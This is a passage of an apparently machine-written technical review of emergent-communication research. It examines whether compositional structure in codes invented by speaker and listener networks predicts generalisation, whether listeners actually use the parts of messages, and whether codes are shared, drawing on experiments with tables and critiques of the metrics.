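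Researchers can't choose how structured a trained speaker's code will be, so Kharitonov and Baroni replaced the speaker with fixed rules and trained only the listener. Their objects had two attributes with 31 values each, and they held out a fifth of the objects. They used the slot and modular languages and gave the listener three tasks. The table shows an LSTM listener's percentage accuracy on new combinations.

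| What the listener must output | Slot language | Modular language |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 97 | 8 |
| a − b and a + b, modulo 31 | 6 | 97 |
| Two other linear combinations of a and b, modulo 31 | 0 | 0 |

In the second task, each symbol of the modular language is already one of the answers, so the listener only has to copy it, and it learned to do so in about 5 passes through the training data. With the slot language, the listener has to convert the symbols by doing the arithmetic itself, which took about 20 passes to learn. In the third task, neither language gave the answer directly, and the listener needed 27 to 30 passes with either one.

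A second experiment used points in a circle. One language described each point by its horizontal and vertical coordinates, rounded to a grid. The other did the same after rotating the circle by 45 degrees, so each symbol depended equally on both original coordinates. Listeners learned to recover the original point about equally well from either language, both in training and on new points, because a network's final layer can undo a rotation as easily as it can copy a coordinate.

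Kharitonov and Baroni conclude that compositionality has no special value apart from the task. They suggest that researchers stop treating it as a goal and aim directly for codes that are quick to learn and that work on new inputs.

The results support the point about tasks, but the slot language had a large advantage in the usual game. When the listener had to name a and b, accuracy was 97 percent with the slot language and 8 percent with the modular one. The modular language is therefore not an example of a code that looks unstructured but works on new combinations. Chaabouni and colleagues' networks could extend their low-posdis language to new objects, whatever rule it follows, but Kharitonov and Baroni's listeners could not do the same with modular arithmetic in their smaller world.

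### A value with only three training examples

Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, accept that compositionality is useful only for some tasks. But they argue that in real life the same elements recur across situations and matter directly, which is why languages have a word for "water" and not one for "water and the wind is blowing". They think splitting the data randomly into training and test sets makes the test too easy for compositionality to matter.

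They reused Chaabouni and colleagues' world of two attributes with 100 values each, but made one value rare. The value 0 appeared in only three training objects, (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The other 196 objects containing a 0 formed an "out-of-domain" test. The networks also trained on 90 percent of the objects without a 0, and the rest formed an "in-domain" test. For each attribute, 0 therefore appeared in only two training objects, while every other value appeared in about 89.

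Auersperger and Pecina compared the standard networks with a design that had done well on other tests of recombination. The second design uses attention, which lets a network give different weights to different parts of its input. The table shows averages over 20 runs of each design.

| | Standard networks | Networks with attention |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, in-domain test | 91% | 98% |
| Accuracy, out-of-domain test | 0% | 42% |
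| Posdis | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Topsim | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Bosdis | 0.67 | 0.11 |

Accuracy averaged 42 percent, but the runs fell into three groups, near 0, 50 and 100 percent. The networks usually named the ordinary value correctly, so a run's accuracy depended on whether they could handle a 0 in both attributes, only one or neither. No run with both low posdis and low topsim did well, while many with high scores failed. Auersperger and Pecina conclude that compositionality is necessary but not sufficient for success on new combinations, the reverse of what Chaabouni and colleagues concluded.

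The experiment shows that a random split can hide a serious weakness. The standard networks got 91 percent of ordinary new combinations right but none of those with the rare value. The earlier counterexamples still stand, because those languages did work on new combinations of ordinary values. The claims that structure is necessary and that it is not necessary are based on two different tests.

The evidence that structure is necessary for success is also incomplete. The standard networks had lower posdis and topsim and never succeeded, but they also differed from the others in design. Attention may have improved both the codes and the handling of rare values, without one causing the other. Forty runs are also too few to rule out an exception.

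The structure scores also need care, because Auersperger and Pecina calculated them on the out-of-domain objects. Each of these objects has a 0 in one attribute and a different value in the other, so knowing either attribute gives information about the other. Even a perfect slot code would have a posdis of only about 0.77 on this set, and the networks with attention came close, at 0.71. But these scores aren't comparable with those of Chaabouni and colleagues, and we can't use them to tell whether structure in the training messages would have predicted success.

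Another experiment gives clearer evidence that structure isn't sufficient for success on new combinations. Auersperger and Pecina trained each network alone on the same hand-made compositional code, in which some values took one symbol and others took the same symbol twice. On the rare value, the listener with attention scored 100 percent, the standard listener 44 percent, and a smaller standard listener 81 percent. All three received equally structured messages, so the difference came from the listeners.

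Auersperger and Pecina acknowledge that one or two examples may be too few for a network to learn what a symbol means. Their test therefore measures how quickly networks learn a new word as well as how well they combine known ones. They consider the test fair because, they argue, people can do both.

### A smaller drop or a higher score

Andreas's results depend on how one measures success. Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks on a game in which the speaker described two objects with two attributes each, and the listener received partial credit for partly correct answers. Each run held out a third of the possible targets. Andreas measured structure with tree reconstruction error, which is low for compositional codes.

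Codes with lower errors, which are the more structured ones, had a smaller drop in reward between training and new targets (correlation 0.50), but they also had lower reward overall (correlation 0.57). Whether structure appears to help or hurt therefore depends on which of these two measures a researcher uses.

Much of this comes from speakers that send the same message for everything, whose listeners do equally badly on all targets. But among pairs that earned more than half the possible reward on new targets, the correlations were still 0.60 for the drop and 0.38 for the reward.

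Andreas also gives an example of two languages with errors of 4.30 and 2.96, where a higher error means a less compositional language. Their listeners earned 0.61 and 0.59 on new targets, so the less compositional language did slightly better. This is another reason to doubt that success on new combinations requires a good structure score.

### Describing the hidden properties of a ball

Kaszyński's experiment uses simulated videos of a ball that slides down a ramp and bounces. Speakers have to convey the ball's elasticity and friction, which no single frame shows directly. Each property has five values, giving 25 combinations with 12 videos each. The Latin square holds out five combinations for testing, so there are 240 training videos and 60 test videos.

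In the basic two-agent version, one speaker watches two videos and sends a message about each, made of two symbols from a vocabulary of five. The listener reads both messages and says which ball is more elastic and which has more friction. Random guessing would get both answers right a quarter of the time. During training, Kaszyński replaced the listeners with untrained ones every 40 passes through the data, to favour codes that are easy to learn.

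Kaszyński counted a code as compositional if its posdis, calculated with the more generous denominator, was above 0.4. Of the 80 runs, 43 met this threshold. Most of the others were below 0.3, so the runs formed two fairly distinct groups. The compositional runs averaged 79.3 percent accuracy on new combinations, and the others averaged 75.9 percent. The difference is statistically significant but small compared with the variation between runs. If one picked a run at random from each group, the compositional one would do better only about two times in three. Across all 80 runs, posdis and topsim each had a correlation of 0.43 with accuracy on new combinations.

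The results were very different with four speakers per video, each of which saw two of the eight frames and sent two symbols. All 80 runs had a posdis close to 1, and accuracy on new combinations averaged 98.3 percent. With three speakers, all 20 runs were compositional and accuracy was 98.1 percent.

Adding speakers changes several things at once, so Kaszyński ran two controls. One assigned the frames to speakers at random, to test whether they were specialising because one saw the slide and another saw the bounce. All 20 runs were still compositional, with 97.3 percent accuracy, so the order of the frames doesn't explain the result.

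The other control gave a single speaker four symbols per video. Only 7 of 20 runs were compositional, and accuracy was 87.1 percent. Kaszyński concludes that the number of speakers matters and the amount they can send does not. But four speakers with two symbols each send eight symbols in total, which allows 390,625 different messages, compared with 625 in the control. The control therefore doesn't rule out an effect of longer messages.

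Longer messages seem to help. In the control, moving from two symbols to four raised accuracy from about 77 to 87 percent, while the share of compositional runs fell from 54 to 35 percent. The near-perfect accuracy of the four-speaker groups may therefore be due as much to their extra symbols as to their structure.

Other comparisons also count against a close link between compositionality and accuracy on new combinations. When listeners were not replaced, only 20 percent of two-agent runs were compositional, yet accuracy on new combinations averaged 77.7 percent, about the same as with replacement. With real videos of falling objects, using four speakers instead of two raised the share of compositional runs from 30 to 90 percent, but accuracy on both properties fell from 55.0 to 52.8 percent.

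Structured messages can't make up for information missing from the speakers' input. In a simulation of two colliding balls, four speakers using features from an image-recognition network had an average posdis of 0.90 but an accuracy of only 77.7 percent. A network that compared the features directly, without messages, scored 78.7 percent. When the features came from a network trained on video, which captured motion better, the speakers' accuracy rose to 87.4 percent.

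The small grid also limits the conclusions, because only five combinations were new and more runs on the same grid wouldn't reveal whether some of them were unusually easy or hard. Comparing values is easier than naming them, which may explain why these networks succeeded even though Chaabouni and colleagues found that small worlds lead to failure. A listener that mistakes an elasticity of 0.7 for 0.9 still answers correctly if the other ball's elasticity is 0.1. When Kaszyński trained a network to name the elasticity from a single message, it got only 23 percent right on new combinations, where chance was 20 percent, even though the speaker's posdis was 0.92.

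### Why the studies disagree

The next table compares three studies that correlated structure with accuracy across runs. The first row covers Chaabouni and colleagues' setting with 100 values per attribute, and the last row covers Kaszyński's two-agent runs.

| Study | Possible objects | Share in training | Accuracy on new combinations | Correlation with structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaabouni and colleagues | 10,000 | 90% | Above 98% in many runs | No clear correlation |
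| Cheng and colleagues | 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 57% on average | About 0.8 for topsim, 0.29 for posdis |
| Kaszyński | 25 | 80% | About 78% on average | 0.43 for both |

The results most likely differ because the tests differ in how much room they leave for accuracy to vary between runs. If nearly every pair gets nearly everything right, there is little variation for structure to predict. Cheng and colleagues' 30 pairs saw far fewer of the possible objects and varied widely in accuracy. Pairs that were better on training objects also tended to be better on new ones, but topsim still had a correlation of about 0.74 with success on new objects when training accuracy was held constant.

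*Information Structure in Mappings* found the same pattern during training. At first, more regular languages did much better on new objects, but the correlation disappeared once the languages were regular enough to work reliably. More structure may therefore make little difference beyond that point.

In a related explanation, Rita and colleagues propose that earlier researchers could have missed the link because ordinary training produced only a narrow range of topsim and of accuracy on new objects. When they varied how long their replacement listeners trained, the two measures rose and fell together. Simpler ways to prevent overfitting had a similar effect. For example, penalising large weights and removing a normalisation step raised accuracy per attribute from 58 to 87 percent and topsim from 0.22 to 0.30.

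This can't fully explain Chaabouni and colleagues' result, since topsim ranged from 0.11 to 0.64 among their most accurate languages. The link Rita and colleagues found may also have a common cause. A listener that overfits could make the speaker's code less regular and, separately, harder to use for new objects.

The choice of score also matters, but the studies disagree about which score is the problem. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) attributes the missing correlation to topsim, which treats harmless variation as a lack of structure. The review also cites an experiment in which people, small recurrent networks and GPT-3 all learned structured languages better and extended them better to new cases. But Chaabouni and colleagues found no general correlation with posdis or bosdis either. In Cheng and colleagues' study, topsim was the best of four predictors,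 and posdis, the score most often linked to success in the other studies, was not a significant predictor.

More recent results with images are also mixed. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* compared training methods on a split that held out some combinations of values but kept every individual value in training. The listener had to reconstruct the whole image. For pictures of a robot arm, the method with the highest topsim had a larger reconstruction error (0.020) than the standard method (0.015). For pictures of simple 3D shapes, the method with the highest topsim had a smaller error (0.194) than the standard method (0.212), but another method with slightly lower topsim had an even smaller error (0.176).

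Nearly all these comparisons don't show whether structure causes success, because the researchers either measured whatever structure happened to appear or changed the training method, which can affect accuracy in other ways. Kharitonov and Baroni changed only the language, so their experiment best isolates the effect of structure on a listener. With the slot language, accuracy was 89 percentage points higher when the listener had to name the attributes, and 91 points lower when it had to name their difference and sum.

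## Whether the listener uses the parts of the message

Posdis, topsim and the decoders show what an outside analyst can find in a code, but the listener may interpret the same messages differently. To learn what the listener relies on, researchers have to change the messages and see how the listener's answers change.

### One code, several possible listeners

In the slot language, a listener could read a from the first symbol and b from the second. It could also store all 25 messages in a table, where 2 3 is a single item that stands for (2, 3) and nothing records that 2 3 and 2 4 have anything in common. Both listeners are always right, and the speaker's messages are the same for both, so posdis is 1 and the per-position decoder works perfectly in either case.

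In the repeating language, both symbols give a, so a listener might read only the first, only the second, or both. No analysis of the speaker's messages can show which, because the two symbols are always the same. A researcher can test this by sending the listener 2 4, a message the speaker never sends. A listener that reads only the first symbol will answer a = 2, and one that reads only the second will answer a = 4.

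High accuracy on held-out combinations rules out a pure table, but it doesn't show which symbols the listener uses for which attribute.

### Shuffling one position at a time

Chaabouni and colleagues tested the listeners of two of their languages, with posdis scores of 0.70 and 0.05. They kept only the messages that the listener had decoded correctly (more than 99 percent), so accuracy started at 100 percent. They then shuffled the symbols in one or two of the three positions across messages and gave the results to the same listener. In another test, they rearranged the symbols within each message.

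The table shows the listener's accuracy in percent, averaged over ten shuffles. With 100 values per attribute, guessing would get 1 percent right.

| Positions left intact | Posdis 0.70: attribute 1 | Attribute 2 | Both | Posdis 0.05: attribute 1 | Attribute 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Only 2 | 1 | 68 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Only 3 | 89 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
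| 2 and 3 | 89 | 69 | 61 | 31 | 18 | 6 |
| 1 and 3 | 100 | 3 | 3 | 30 | 25 | 8 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 15 | 20 | 3 |
| None (symbols moved within the message) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

In the first language, the listener gets attribute 1 mainly from position 3 and attribute 2 mainly from position 2. Position 1 is nearly useless alone, but adding it to position 3 raises accuracy on attribute 1 from 89 to 100 percent, and adding it to position 2 raises accuracy on attribute 2 from 68 to 100 percent. Chaabouni and colleagues call this "leaky disentanglement".

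The listener does worse with position 1 alone than the symbol there would allow. According to the information table for this language, that symbol leaves about 2.6 nats of uncertainty about attribute 2. The best possible guess from it would be right at least e^−2.6, or about 7 percent, of the time, but the listener was right only 3 percent of the time. This is probably because shuffling replaces the symbol in position 2 with one from another message, which indicates the wrong value, and the listener follows it. The test therefore shows which position the listener follows when several conflict, and it can underestimate what the listener could learn from one position if the others were missing.

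In the second language, no single position is enough to identify either attribute, and even with two positions intact, the listener's accuracy on either attribute is at most 31 percent. The listener was right about more than 99 percent of new objects, so it isn't using a table of whole messages. It must be combining symbols in a way that fails when any of them is wrong. Order also matters, because moving the symbols within a message destroys nearly all the information.

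With positions 2 and 3 intact, the listener got attribute 1 right 31 percent of the time, attribute 2 right 18 percent, and both right 6 percent, as expected if the errors were independent. This code therefore also doesn't work like the modular language, in which changing either symbol always changes both a and b, so the listener would get both attributes right or both wrong.

### Erasing symbols

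Kaszyński erased symbols instead of shuffling them. The speaker came from the experiment with balls on a ramp and had a posdis of 0.753, by Kaszyński's formula. It used one symbol mainly for a ball's elasticity and another mainly for its friction. Kaszyński froze this speaker and trained a listener to judge whether ball A's elasticity is greater than ball B's friction, a question the speaker had never trained for. To answer it, the listener needs a different symbol from each message. The listener was right 93.8 percent of the time on held-out combinations.

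The listener receives each symbol as five numbers, one of which is 1 and the others 0. Kaszyński erased a symbol by setting all five to 0.

| Erased symbol | Needed for the question? | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of A | Yes | 14.7 |
| Friction of A | No | 0.4 |
| Elasticity of B | No | 2.9 |
| Friction of B | Yes | 15.2 |

Accuracy fell by only 15 points, even though the erased symbol carries half of what the listener needs, probably because a listener can often answer correctly from one value. If A's elasticity is at the lowest level, for example, it can't be greater than B's friction. With five equally common levels, a listener that knows only one of the two values can be right 76 percent of the time, or 80 percent if the two are never equal. Accuracy after the erasures was about 79 percent, so the listener seems to have lost nearly everything it was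 getting from the erased symbol, while still making full use of the other.

A second experiment used real videos of objects hanging from springs. Two speakers each described part of the footage, and the listener had to identify which of two objects had more mass. This time Kaszyński erased each speaker's whole message in turn. Accuracy was 89.8 percent with both messages and fell by 7.8 points without one speaker's message and by 2.1 points without the other's.

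Kaszyński concludes that the compositional structure carries over to real video, but this result is much weaker than the one with the ramp. The listener relied more on one speaker than on the other, but it judged only mass, so there was no second property that the erasure could have left intact. Erasing both speakers' messages lowered accuracy by about 40 points, to chance, although the drops from erasing each one alone add up to only 10. Each message must have contained a good deal of information that the listener could also get from the other, which erasing one at a time doesn't reveal.

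Selective effects of this kind don't require symbols. In a simulation of colliding balls, Kaszyński let the speakers send continuous numbers instead, then erased blocks of those numbers. The erasures scored 0.72 on how far they affected only the targeted property, compared with 0.81 for symbols.

### Messages the listener has never met

What the test can show depends on whether the altered message is familiar to the listener. In the slot language, every possible message belongs to some object. Changing the first symbol of 2 3 to 4 gives 4 3, the message for (4, 3). A listener that reads the symbols separately will change its answer for a and keep its answer for b, but so will a listener that looks up 4 3 in a table. Shuffling can't distinguish between these two listeners when a code uses all its possible messages.

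The languages of Chaabouni and colleagues have a million possible messages for 10,000 objects. In the first language, only about one in 90 combinations of the symbols the speaker uses is a message it sends. So nearly all the messages with two shuffled positions were new to the listener, yet it still got attribute 1 right 89 percent of the time from position 3. A listener that had only memorized whole messages couldn't do this, so a good result is more convincing when the messages are unfamiliar.

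A bad result is less convincing when the altered message is unlike any the listener met in training. Training doesn't directly affect how a network responds to such messages, so the listener may answer wrongly because the message is unfamiliar, not because it has lost a meaningful part. This may be partly why the second language's listener failed. Erasing symbols is even riskier, because the speaker always sends a symbol in every position.

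Erasing Kaszyński's irrelevant symbols hardly affected accuracy, which is a partial check on this. But a listener that ignores a position will also ignore any strange input there. The 79 percent accuracy after the other erasures is better evidence, because a listener disrupted by such input would probably have done worse than one that had only the remaining value.

### Writing to the listener

In a more demanding test, researchers compose a message from parts whose meanings they think they know, and predict the listener's answer. *Speaking Your Language* (Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues, 2024) used this test in a game about positions in a sequence.

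The listener sees a sequence of different numbers between 0 and 59, along with five candidates for the target. The speaker sees only five neighbouring numbers from the sequence, with the target blanked out, so it has to describe the target's position, for example "two places to the right of 18", using three symbols from an alphabet of 26. All 16 trained pairs were right more than 98 percent of the time.

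To build a dictionary for each pair, Lipinski and colleagues counted how often each message, or part of a message, occurred with each feature of what the speaker saw. They measured the association with normalised pointwise mutual information,

NPMI(x, y) = log[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / (−log p(x, y)),

which is 1 if x and y always occur together, 0 if they are independent and −1 if they never occur together. An association above a chosen threshold became a dictionary entry. For parts of messages, the method first looked for symbols that went with a number, then checked whether the rest of the message went with that number's place relative to the target.

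In one pair's code, 0 2 meant the number 18, and a 7 before it meant that the target was two places to the right. The composed message 7 0 2 should therefore lead the listener to the number two places to the right of 18. Other messages had a meaning only as a whole, such as 11 11 11, which meant that the target was at the start of the sequence.

The researchers then chose entries at random, created situations that fitted them, and sent the resulting messages to the trained listeners. Random guessing would be correct 20 percent of the time.

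| Message | Average accuracy | Best pair |
|---|---|---|
| Whole message for a target at or next to either end of the sequence | 90% | 94% |
| Whole message for a number and its place | 36% | 37% |
| Composed: number only, with 0 in place of the other part | 22% | 28% |
| Composed: number and place | 30% | 78% |

This is a stronger test than decoding. Successful decoding shows only that the speaker's messages contain the information. Here the researcher writes the message, and the prediction succeeds only if the dictionary is right and the listener uses the parts as the dictionary defines them. The test is also more specific than shuffling, because it predicts the listener's answer, not just a drop in its accuracy. Mu and Goodman's test with rebuilt messages had the same advantage, but they used neural networks to write the messages and so had no readable dictionary.

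The 90 percent result confirms that the dictionary has the meanings of these messages right, but it isn't evidence that listeners use parts. The speaker also sends these as complete messages, so a listener that looked up whole messages in a table would pass too. They also cover only a few special cases, about 1 to 2 percent of the data.

The best result for composed messages, 78 percent, is much stronger evidence that listeners read messages part by part, but it comes from a minority of pairs. Only about a quarter of the pairs had identifiable symbols for places. Since the average for composed messages was 30 percent, fewer than one pair in five could have reached 75 percent unless others did worse than chance. Lipinski and colleagues also chose the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy in this same test, which biases the results somewhat upward. Some composed messages may also have been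 ones the speaker already used. Sending only new combinations would rule this out.

The other listeners may have used the parts despite the low average. Lipinski and colleagues suggest that some parts may go only with certain others, just as English speakers say "pilot a plane" but not "pilot a car". A random combination would then be as odd to the listener as a shuffled message. The codes may also combine parts by a rule other than placing them side by side.

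Even the best pair scored only 28 percent with numbers alone, which is surprisingly low. The target is usually within two places of the number, and the randomly drawn wrong candidates rarely are, so a listener that understood only "18" could pick the right candidate about 90 percent of the time. The listener that reached 78 percent with both parts could therefore make little use of the number alone. It may have learned to interpret the two parts only together. But 0 is an ordinary symbol in these codes, so the listener may also have interpreted it as describing some other place.

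### "Dress" and "rouge"

Philosophers have studied much simpler models of signalling, in which players learn by drawing balls from urns, and asked whether a listener can use one part of a message without the other. Franke objected that nothing in these models justifies assuming that the parts of a complex signal mean anything to the players themselves. LaCroix (2025), in *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals*, made the objection precise by calculating what happens when one part changes.

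David Freeborn's *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* illustrates the calculation with a professor who wears a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit or a blue suit, all equally often. One speaker names the garment and another names the colour. The listener has an urn for each pair of words, such as "dress, red", with balls for the four possible answers. It chooses its answer by drawing a ball from the urn for the pair it hears. If the answer is right, it adds another ball of the same kind, which makes that answer more likely the next time it hears that pair.

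Once the players have learned the code, each pair of words gives the listener log₂ 4 = 2 bits, enough to identify the outfit. Then the second speaker starts saying "rouge" instead of "red". The speakers' code is as regular as before, but the listener has never received the pair "dress, rouge". Its urn for that pair starts with one ball for each answer, so the pair gives it 0 bits.

A listener that understood "dress" would still know that the professor was wearing one of two dresses. Each would have a probability of ½ instead of ¼, a gain of log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit. The new word appears in half of all messages, so this listener would lose ½ bit on average. The listener with an urn for each pair loses 1 bit on average, because the unfamiliar word also makes the familiar one useless.

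LaCroix concludes that the code is compositional for the speakers but not for the listener, which treats each pair as a single unit. The same thing happens when a word is added to the code rather than replaced. By contrast, a person who understands "the book" but not "put down" should at least realise that "put down the book" has something to do with a book.

LaCroix also claims that a different learning rule can't solve the problem, because the argument concerns how the players behave at a given moment, not how they came to behave that way. On this view, the game has to change. One proposal adds "executive" players, who decide which of the basic speakers should talk and tell the basic listener how to interpret the result.

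### Listeners that learn from each part

Freeborn accepts the criticism of the usual models but rejects the conclusion that the game must change. The listener in LaCroix's calculation loses everything it had learned about "dress" because it kept records only for pairs, so Freeborn changes what the listener records.

The simpler of two designs, the "minimalist" listener, has one urn for each word. When it correctly answers "red dress", it adds a ball for that answer to both the "red" urn and the "dress" urn. After long training, the "dress" urn contains about equal numbers of balls for the two dresses, and the "red" urn about equal numbers for the two red outfits. If the listener combined the urns and drew a ball, it would answer "red dress" only half the time, and "blue dress" or "red suit" a quarter of the time each.

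The listener therefore needs a rule that favours the leading answer more strongly. Freeborn uses the softmax function, which gives an answer with share x a probability proportional to exp(x/T). With T = 0.05, for example, shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.987, 0.007, 0.007 and nearly 0. In simulations, this listener learned the code and lost only about half a bit when a word changed. Freeborn points out that this listener is equivalent to a very simple neural network with the words as inputs and the answers as outputs.

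The "generalist" listener keeps records for single words and for pairs. It uses the pairs to choose its answers, so it doesn't need the softmax rule, and it learns the code as often as the usual listener does. How much information it loses when it hears "rouge" depends on how it treats new words. If it treats every pair containing "rouge" as new, it loses almost a full bit. If it assumes the new word is unrelated to what it already knows about "dress", it loses only about half a bit. The same records can produce either result, so failure on an unfamiliar message doesn't prove that a listener never learned the parts.

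One might object that these listeners have the solution built in. Freeborn replies that they are more general learners that could also learn other ways of combining words, and that limiting a listener to whole messages is just as much a design choice. One might also object that the final answer still depends on the whole message. Freeborn agrees but doesn't see this as a problem, because any listener must eventually combine what it has learned from the parts. The important point is that the listener can still use one part when another is missing.

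This is a convincing answer to the claim that the game has to change, since Freeborn's listeners play the same game. But the designs are evidence only that a listener *can* learn from parts, not that listeners in general will. LaCroix and Freeborn also disagree about Franke's own solution, in which rewarding one signal also strengthens similar signals. LaCroix argues that the listener would still lose all the information in a message that contains a new word, while Freeborn thinks the familiar word would keep its meaning. Freeborn's reservation is that the designer has to tell the players in advance which signals are similar.

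A neural listener can learn from the parts of a message, but it may also memorise whole messages, so its design alone doesn't show which it does. Researchers could test this directly with a version of "rouge". In the more structured language of Chaabouni and colleagues, the speaker never used four of the 100 symbols in position 2. If researchers put one of these there in an otherwise normal message, a listener that reads the parts should still get attribute 1 right but have much more trouble identifying attribute 2.

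## Whether the code is shared beyond the original pair

Altering messages can show how one listener uses one speaker's code. Researchers often want to go further and say that the two networks share a symbolic structure, which can mean at least three things:

- The speaker and listener have a common convention, so the listener takes each message to mean what the speaker uses it for.
- An outsider can understand the code, either by learning it from examples or by reading it straight away.
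- The two networks represent the parts of an object in similar ways internally.

Each of these can be true without the others. For example, a listener that stores the slot language as a table of 25 messages shares the speaker's convention but has no separate representation of the parts. An outsider could still learn the same language part by part.

The three claims also need different tests. Accuracy is evidence of a common convention if it is higher than a listener could reach without having learned the code. Testing whether outsiders can understand the code requires a new listener or reader. The third claim requires looking inside both networks, because two networks can give the same answers through different computations.

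### Success without a common vocabulary

Even a shared convention can mean less than it seems to. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained populations of ten agents to refer to items in a scene with a single symbol from a vocabulary of 100. In one version, half the agents always spoke and the other half always listened. In the other, every agent did both, and listeners also learned to imitate the speakers they heard.

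The table shows how often the agents succeeded and how likely two of them were to use the same symbol for the same item in the same scene, both in percent.

| Scenes | Fixed roles: success | Same symbol | Both roles: success | Same symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 97.4 | 5.8 | 99.1 | 93.2 |
| Named objects in photographs | 97.9 | 1.6 | 99.6 | 94.1 |
| Faces | 88.5 | 13.8 | 97.4 | 82.7 |
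| Everyday photographs | 82.6 | 10.1 | 96.5 | 81.9 |

With fixed roles, the speakers relied on different sets of symbols, and the listeners learned to understand each speaker. Imitation explains only part of the difference between these agents and those that took both roles. On faces, agents that took both roles without imitating still used the same symbol 68 percent of the time, while adding imitation to the fixed roles raised agreement only from 14 to 19 percent.

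High accuracy shows that listeners understand the speakers they trained with, but not that the speakers would choose the same words as each other. Testing that requires at least two speakers.

### Fresh listeners

Researchers test whether an outsider can learn a code by freezing the speaker and training a new listener on its messages. The new listener can also memorise an arbitrary code, so its learning speed and its accuracy on held-out combinations are more informative than its final training accuracy.

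Li and Bowling used this method in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*. They found that fresh listeners learned hand-made languages more easily when the languages were compositional. They also found that speakers developed more structured codes when they had to teach new listeners.

Chaabouni and colleagues extended the first result to codes that networks had invented. Using their world of two attributes with 100 values each, they ran 30 games for each message length and vocabulary size and kept the pairs that got at least 80 percent of new combinations right. For each speaker, they trained three new listeners of each of three designs: the original listener's design, a recurrent network with a tenth as many units, and a feedforward network that received the whole message at once. They measured learning speed by the area under the curve of training accuracy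 over time, which is larger for a listener that improves early.

The table shows rank correlations for messages of three symbols from a vocabulary of 100.

| | Same design | Smaller network | Feedforward network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posdis and learning speed | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Bosdis and learning speed | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Topsim and learning speed | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Posdis and accuracy on new combinations | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
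| Bosdis and accuracy on new combinations | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Topsim and accuracy on new combinations | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

This is the clearest benefit of structure in Chaabouni and colleagues' experiments. The same three scores were almost unrelated to how well the *original* listeners handled new combinations. This may be because an original listener and its speaker adapt to each other during training, as in Rita and colleagues' co-adaptation term, while a new listener has to learn the code as it is.

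The table can't show which kind of structure helps, because the three scores give nearly identical results. If two scores each correlate at 0.87 with learning speed, they must correlate with each other at about 0.5 or higher, far above the correlation of 0.08 between posdis and topsim across all settings.

The weaker correlations are less certain than they look. Chaabouni and colleagues report correlations as small as 0.27 as significant at the 1 percent level. That takes about 90 observations, so they seem to have counted each fresh listener separately. But three listeners that learn from the same speaker provide evidence about only one code. With 30 independent codes, a correlation would have to reach about 0.46 to be significant at that level, and the feedforward network's correlations for learning speed are weaker than that.

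The link also weakened when messages were long. With 12 symbols from a vocabulary of 50, posdis had no significant correlation with learning speed for any of the three designs, and its only significant correlation with accuracy on new combinations was negative, at −0.28. Chaabouni and colleagues averaged the correlations across message lengths and vocabularies, getting 0.59 to 0.79 for learning speed, but they appear to have left out the settings without a significant correlation, which makes the link look stronger.

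A code can also be easy to learn for reasons unrelated to compositionality. Toquebiau and colleagues added a new listener to populations of 100 agents that described colours. The listener needed about 10,000 interactions on average to reach 95 percent success when the agents had not imitated one another, and fewer than 5,000 when they had imitated one another strongly. Every message in this game was a single symbol, so none of the languages was compositional. The listener learned faster after strong imitation because the agents used fewer symbols and used them more consistently.

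Fast learning is therefore evidence of compositionality only if the codes are otherwise comparable. Learning speed also depends on the task, as Kharitonov and Baroni's experiment with the slot and modular languages showed.

### What the two networks have in common inside

A listener can learn a code without representing the objects as the speaker does. Researchers compare the two networks using representational similarity analysis, the method from Bouchacourt and Baroni's photograph game. It correlates the similarities between inputs in one network with those in the other. A correlation of 1 means that pairs of inputs have the same order of similarity in both networks, even if the numbers inside the networks look completely different.

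In *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024) tracked this correlation while pairs learned to distinguish photographs. A fixed image-recognition network turned each photograph into a list of numbers, and the speaker and listener each learned their own way to transform the list. During training, their representations became more like each other's and less like the input. This also happened with different image networks, message lengths and vocabulary sizes.

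The similarity between the speaker's and listener's representations correlated with topsim at 0.838. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that a listener can align with a speaker more easily if the speaker's messages are structured, so topsim indirectly measures how well the two networks have aligned. If so, a training method that raises topsim may make the networks more alike without improving the language in any other way.

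The correlation alone doesn't establish this. Topsim also correlated at 0.856 with accuracy on new photographs, so all three measures may simply have been higher in pairs whose training went well.

A second experiment changed the alignment directly. Kouwenhoven and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss,

(1 − r_SL) + (1 − r_SI) + (1 − r_LI),

where S is the speaker, L the listener and I the input, and each r is the correlation between two sets of similarities. The first term alone would not have been enough, because the speaker and listener can agree perfectly after both have drifted away from the input.

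The penalty kept all three correlations high and raised topsim, while accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed about the same. The researchers then tested the pairs on Winoground, a collection of pictures whose captions use the same words in different orders. For example, one picture shows a tree that smashed into a car, and its partner shows a car that smashed into a tree. The penalty did not improve the pairs' performance on these pictures, and they could still communicate about random noise at above-chance rates.

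Higher topsim and closer alignment therefore didn't produce the ability that compositional messages should provide. The test was demanding, though, because training never required the speakers to describe how objects were related.

Drift from the input is also hard to interpret. Suppose the speaker and listener both represent the objects of the 25-object world by a − b and a + b, modulo 5, and the distance between two objects is the number of these values that differ. The two networks agree perfectly, but their distances have a correlation of −0.5 with the number of attributes that differ, the same value as the topsim of the modular language. Both networks keep all the information about the objects but divide it up in an unfamiliar way.

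The analysis also compares whole inputs, so it doesn't show whether either network represents colour separately from shape. A researcher could test this by changing one attribute at a time and checking whether each change has a separate, matching effect in both networks.

### Two language models from different companies

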